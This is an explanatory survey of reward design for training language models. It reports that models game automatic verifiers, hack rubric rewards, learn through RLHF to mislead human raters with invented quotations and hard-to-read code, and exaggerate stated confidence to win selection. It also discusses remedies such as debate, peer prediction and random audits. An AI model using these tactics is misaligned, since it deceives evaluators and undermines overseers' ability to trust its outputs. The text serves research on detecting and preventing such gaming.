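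A model can raise its acceptance rate by listing several answers when raters check only whether the right one appears in the reply. If three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being right, naming the first two raises acceptance from 50% to 80%, and naming all three guarantees it. The designer can remove this advantage by dividing the reward by the number of answers listed. Two answers then earn 0.4 on average, less than the 0.5 for the best answer alone. Whatever the probabilities, a list never earns more on average than the best answer alone, because the average of several numbers is never higher than the largest.

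Some lists are harder to penalize because they replace a different kind of answer, such as a general rule. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to infer rules like "trains carrying red cars go east" from examples. Models trained with automatic checkers often listed each train's direction instead. The checker accepted these lists because it tested only whether the output gave the right direction for each example. Helff and colleagues found this shortcut in reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Olmo3 but not in GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, which were not trained this way. A checker that also tested the answer on unseen trains would catch a plain list, which gives no directions for them.

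Graded rubrics also check a reply item by item, and a reply can satisfy every item yet be poor in ways the rubric doesn't mention. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trained models beat their starting versions on the rubric but lost when strong AI judges compared the replies as a whole. Using a stronger model to apply the rubric doesn't add the missing items, but it did reduce the decline in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on scientific ones. Even the best of these models won only 37.6% of the overall comparisons with its starting version.

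### Persuasive errors

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, provided the first systematic evidence that ordinary training on human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They paid people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The table shows how often people accepted the model's output on questions it got wrong both before and after training.

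| Task and source of the training reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, model of human ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Suppose a designer had measured the 41.0% before training, and raters accepted 90% of right answers. After training, the correction would assign an average 49% probability of being right to answers that are all wrong.

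The models learned ways to get wrong answers accepted. On the passages, they invented quotations and statistics, and they argued consistently for one answer where the untrained model sometimes contradicted itself. On programs, they wrote code too tangled to read easily, so people relied on a few quick tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

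When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model improved at the task and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. They also tried to detect the errors from the model's internal activity. The method had been almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than guessing.

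These models are small and now old, and the time limits were tight, but people still have trouble judging newer assistants' answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants argued for an assigned answer in conversations that averaged 1.2 minutes. Assistants with a good or mixed record persuaded people of false answers. The study found no evidence that true answers were more persuasive than false ones, but it was small and could have missed a modest difference in favor of true answers.

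Plausible explanations can also lead AI judges to accept wrong answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested five prompt changes meant to prevent this. Telling the judge to decide conservatively raised rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and having it answer the question first raised it by 13%. The effect of the conservative instruction ranged from a gain of 22.7 percentage points for one judge to a loss of 1 point for another, so designers need to test it on the judge they use.

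A more ambitious remedy is to train an opponent that argues against the solver. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model solve mathematics problems for a weaker judge model. When the judge saw only the solution, its approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution and received a reward of one minus the solver's. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer in this version.

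Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. The two-point gain is modest. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a designer without true answers wouldn't know when to stop training. But the critic can mislead the judge too. In early runs its critiques grew longer and it won nearly every debate, since the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which excluded some useful detail.

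### Paying raters for honest marks

Raters' pay can reward them for overstating their confidence. Wen and colleagues paid people who judged programs $9 for a correct verdict given with 100% confidence and $1 for a wrong one. Stating 50% confidence paid $2. Someone who was only guessing could therefore earn $5 on average by claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage people from choosing 50%, and they warn that the stated confidences aren't true probabilities.

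If the designer pays for every set that contains the right answer, raters can earn the most with the least effort by marking every option. *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (2015) proposes a bonus based on a few questions with known answers. Raters lose the whole bonus if they leave out the right answer to any of these questions, and each wrong option they mark reduces it by a fixed percentage.

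Suppose the reduction is 10% and there is one such question with ten options. Marking all ten leaves 39% of the bonus. A rater who is sure the answer is A or B keeps 90% by marking both, so she should mark both unless she is more than 90% sure of one. If she is 95% sure of A, she does better by leaving out B, even though she thinks B is possible. Under this scheme, a rater therefore does best by marking every option she considers possible only if she gives each one a probability above 10%.

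When no answers are known, designers can use peer prediction, which scores raters by comparing their reports with those of other raters. The simplest version rewards agreement, but this can favor lazy raters. With the error rates from the start of the section, if 90% of answers are right, two honest raters agree 87.3% of the time, but a rater who accepts everything agrees with an honest one 88.5% of the time. Even a rater who honestly judges an answer wrong should expect another honest rater to accept it with probability 55%, because 39% of honest rejections are mistakes.

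A better method, correlated agreement, takes how often two raters' verdicts match on the same question and subtracts how often they match on different questions. Accepting everything scores zero because the two rates are equal. Honest raters score $0.873-0.796$, or about 0.08. Honest reporting is then the best response when the other rater is honest, and the designer doesn't need questions with known answers.

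*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) reviews the assumptions this method depends on. Raters must treat all questions alike, and the designer must know something about how their judgements are related, for example that they are independent given the truth. Even then, if all raters swapped "accept" and "reject", their scores wouldn't change. Raters could also agree on an easy substitute for reading. If they accepted exactly the longer half of the answers, they would always match on the same question and match half the time on different ones, for a score of 0.5, far more than they would earn by judging honestly.

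Liu and Chen's method relies less on other raters being honest. They estimate the error rates in the other raters' reports and score each rater with a rule that corrects for those errors. Honest reporting is then a rater's best strategy whatever consistent strategy the others use, provided their reports contain some information about the truth. The estimates still require raters to err independently. A persuasive error violates this assumption, and honest raters who all believe it will earn high scores for reporting it.

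Peer prediction can also supply a training reward. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), the reward depends on how well models' answers help predict one another. Training on this reward restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training, even though the model computing the reward had only 135 million parameters. This is evidence that the model computing the reward can be much weaker than the model being trained, but the method still needs peers that don't share the same errors.

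These guarantees all concern the average score, but raters often care about something else, such as a bonus for the top scorers. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can undermine honesty. One existing method pays more for agreement on a rare verdict. In the paper's example, raters reject 11.5% of answers, so agreeing to reject pays 8.7 and agreeing to accept pays 1.1. Honest reporting averages 1.37 per question, while rejecting everything averages 1. But rejecting everything gives an 11.5% chance of the top payment, compared with 5.1% for honest reporting, so a rater who wants only the top payment does better by rejecting everything.

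Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger guarantee. For every possible score, honest reporting must give at least as high a chance of reaching it as any other strategy. Honesty is then best for every rater who prefers higher scores to lower ones, as long as the other raters are honest. The designer can achieve this with a lottery, by rescaling the score to lie between 0 and 1 and using it as the probability of winning a single prize. In the example, an honest rater wins 15.8% of the time, compared with 11.5% for one who rejects everything.

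The lottery adds a lot of luck, which makes it harder to tell careful raters from careless ones. Splitting the questions into groups and holding a lottery for each reduces the luck. Zhang and colleagues also propose enforced agreement, which fixes in advance how many times each verdict may appear. If a rater accepts too many answers, the software changes randomly chosen acceptances to rejections before it counts agreements, so raters gain nothing by accepting more. In their simulations, enforced agreement was usually the best at measuring effort among the methods with the stronger guarantee. The guarantee holds only for reports with two options, which covers accept/reject verdicts but not marked sets.

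### Checking a random sample

An audit by someone who can establish the truth can expose an error that everyone shares, which peer prediction can't do. Audits are expensive, so a designer may check only some answers and score the model on those. This distorts the model's stated confidence if the chance of an audit depends on it. Suppose the designer checks each answer with probability equal to the stated confidence $c$, and unchecked answers score zero. If checked answers incur the Brier loss, the model does best by always stating 0, which avoids every audit. If they score one minus the Brier loss, an audit can't lower the score, and a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 86%.

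Dividing each audited score by the probability of the audit removes the distortion, provided this probability is never zero. An answer with a 5% chance of an audit has its score multiplied by twenty when it is audited, so its average contribution is the same as if the designer had checked everything. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this weighting in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* and set the audit probabilities before seeing the reports. The weighting increases variance, which grows in proportion as audits become rarer.

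Reweighting doesn't help if confidence also brings other benefits. Zhou and colleagues study systems in which several models propose answers and only the most confident ones go forward. A small exaggeration can win selection, and the Brier score penalizes it only slightly. If selection is worth 0.01, the benefit outweighs the penalty for exaggerating by up to 10 percentage points. When the researchers told language models that selection was valuable, stated confidence rose by 22 points on average. Adding the Brier score reduced the increase to 7 points, but 52% of the models that could gain selection by exaggerating still did so. Subtracting the value of selection from the reward nearly eliminated the distortion when the models also had a tool that calculated their expected payoffs. This correction requires the designer to know the value of selection accurately.

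Another approach deliberately makes audits depend on the report. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, consider students who report their own exam scores and want high grades. The teacher chooses a floor $\gamma$. Anyone who reports less gets $\gamma$ without a check. A higher report $r$ leads to a check with probability $(r-\gamma)/r$, and a student whose report proves false gets zero. The average grade from a lie is then

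$$\Big(1-\frac{r-\gamma}{r}\Big)r=\gamma,$$

which an honest student gets anyway, so lying never pays. With a floor of 0.5 and true scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the teacher checks only 15% of students. The cost is that weak students get grades that are too high, by 0.125 on average across the class. Meir and colleagues prove that no other scheme with the same requirements can improve on this trade-off.

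The proof assumes that a check reveals the true score exactly. Auditing one answer can't reveal whether 70% was the right confidence, because the answer is either right or wrong. For such noisy checks, Meir and colleagues build other schemes from proper scoring rules, but these don't have the same proof of optimality.

Audits can also change which answers a model gives. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues audited accepted answers and added a training step that made the wrong ones less likely. They adjusted this step so that, to a first approximation, it didn't slow the growth in acceptance. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them, compared with 2.2% without audits. A small sample was enough to identify the errors because they were all of one simple kind. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that training amplified accepted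 errors more when the model already made the same error across many prompts, and therefore suggests looking for such patterns. Rarer errors that differ from one question to the next would take more audits to find.
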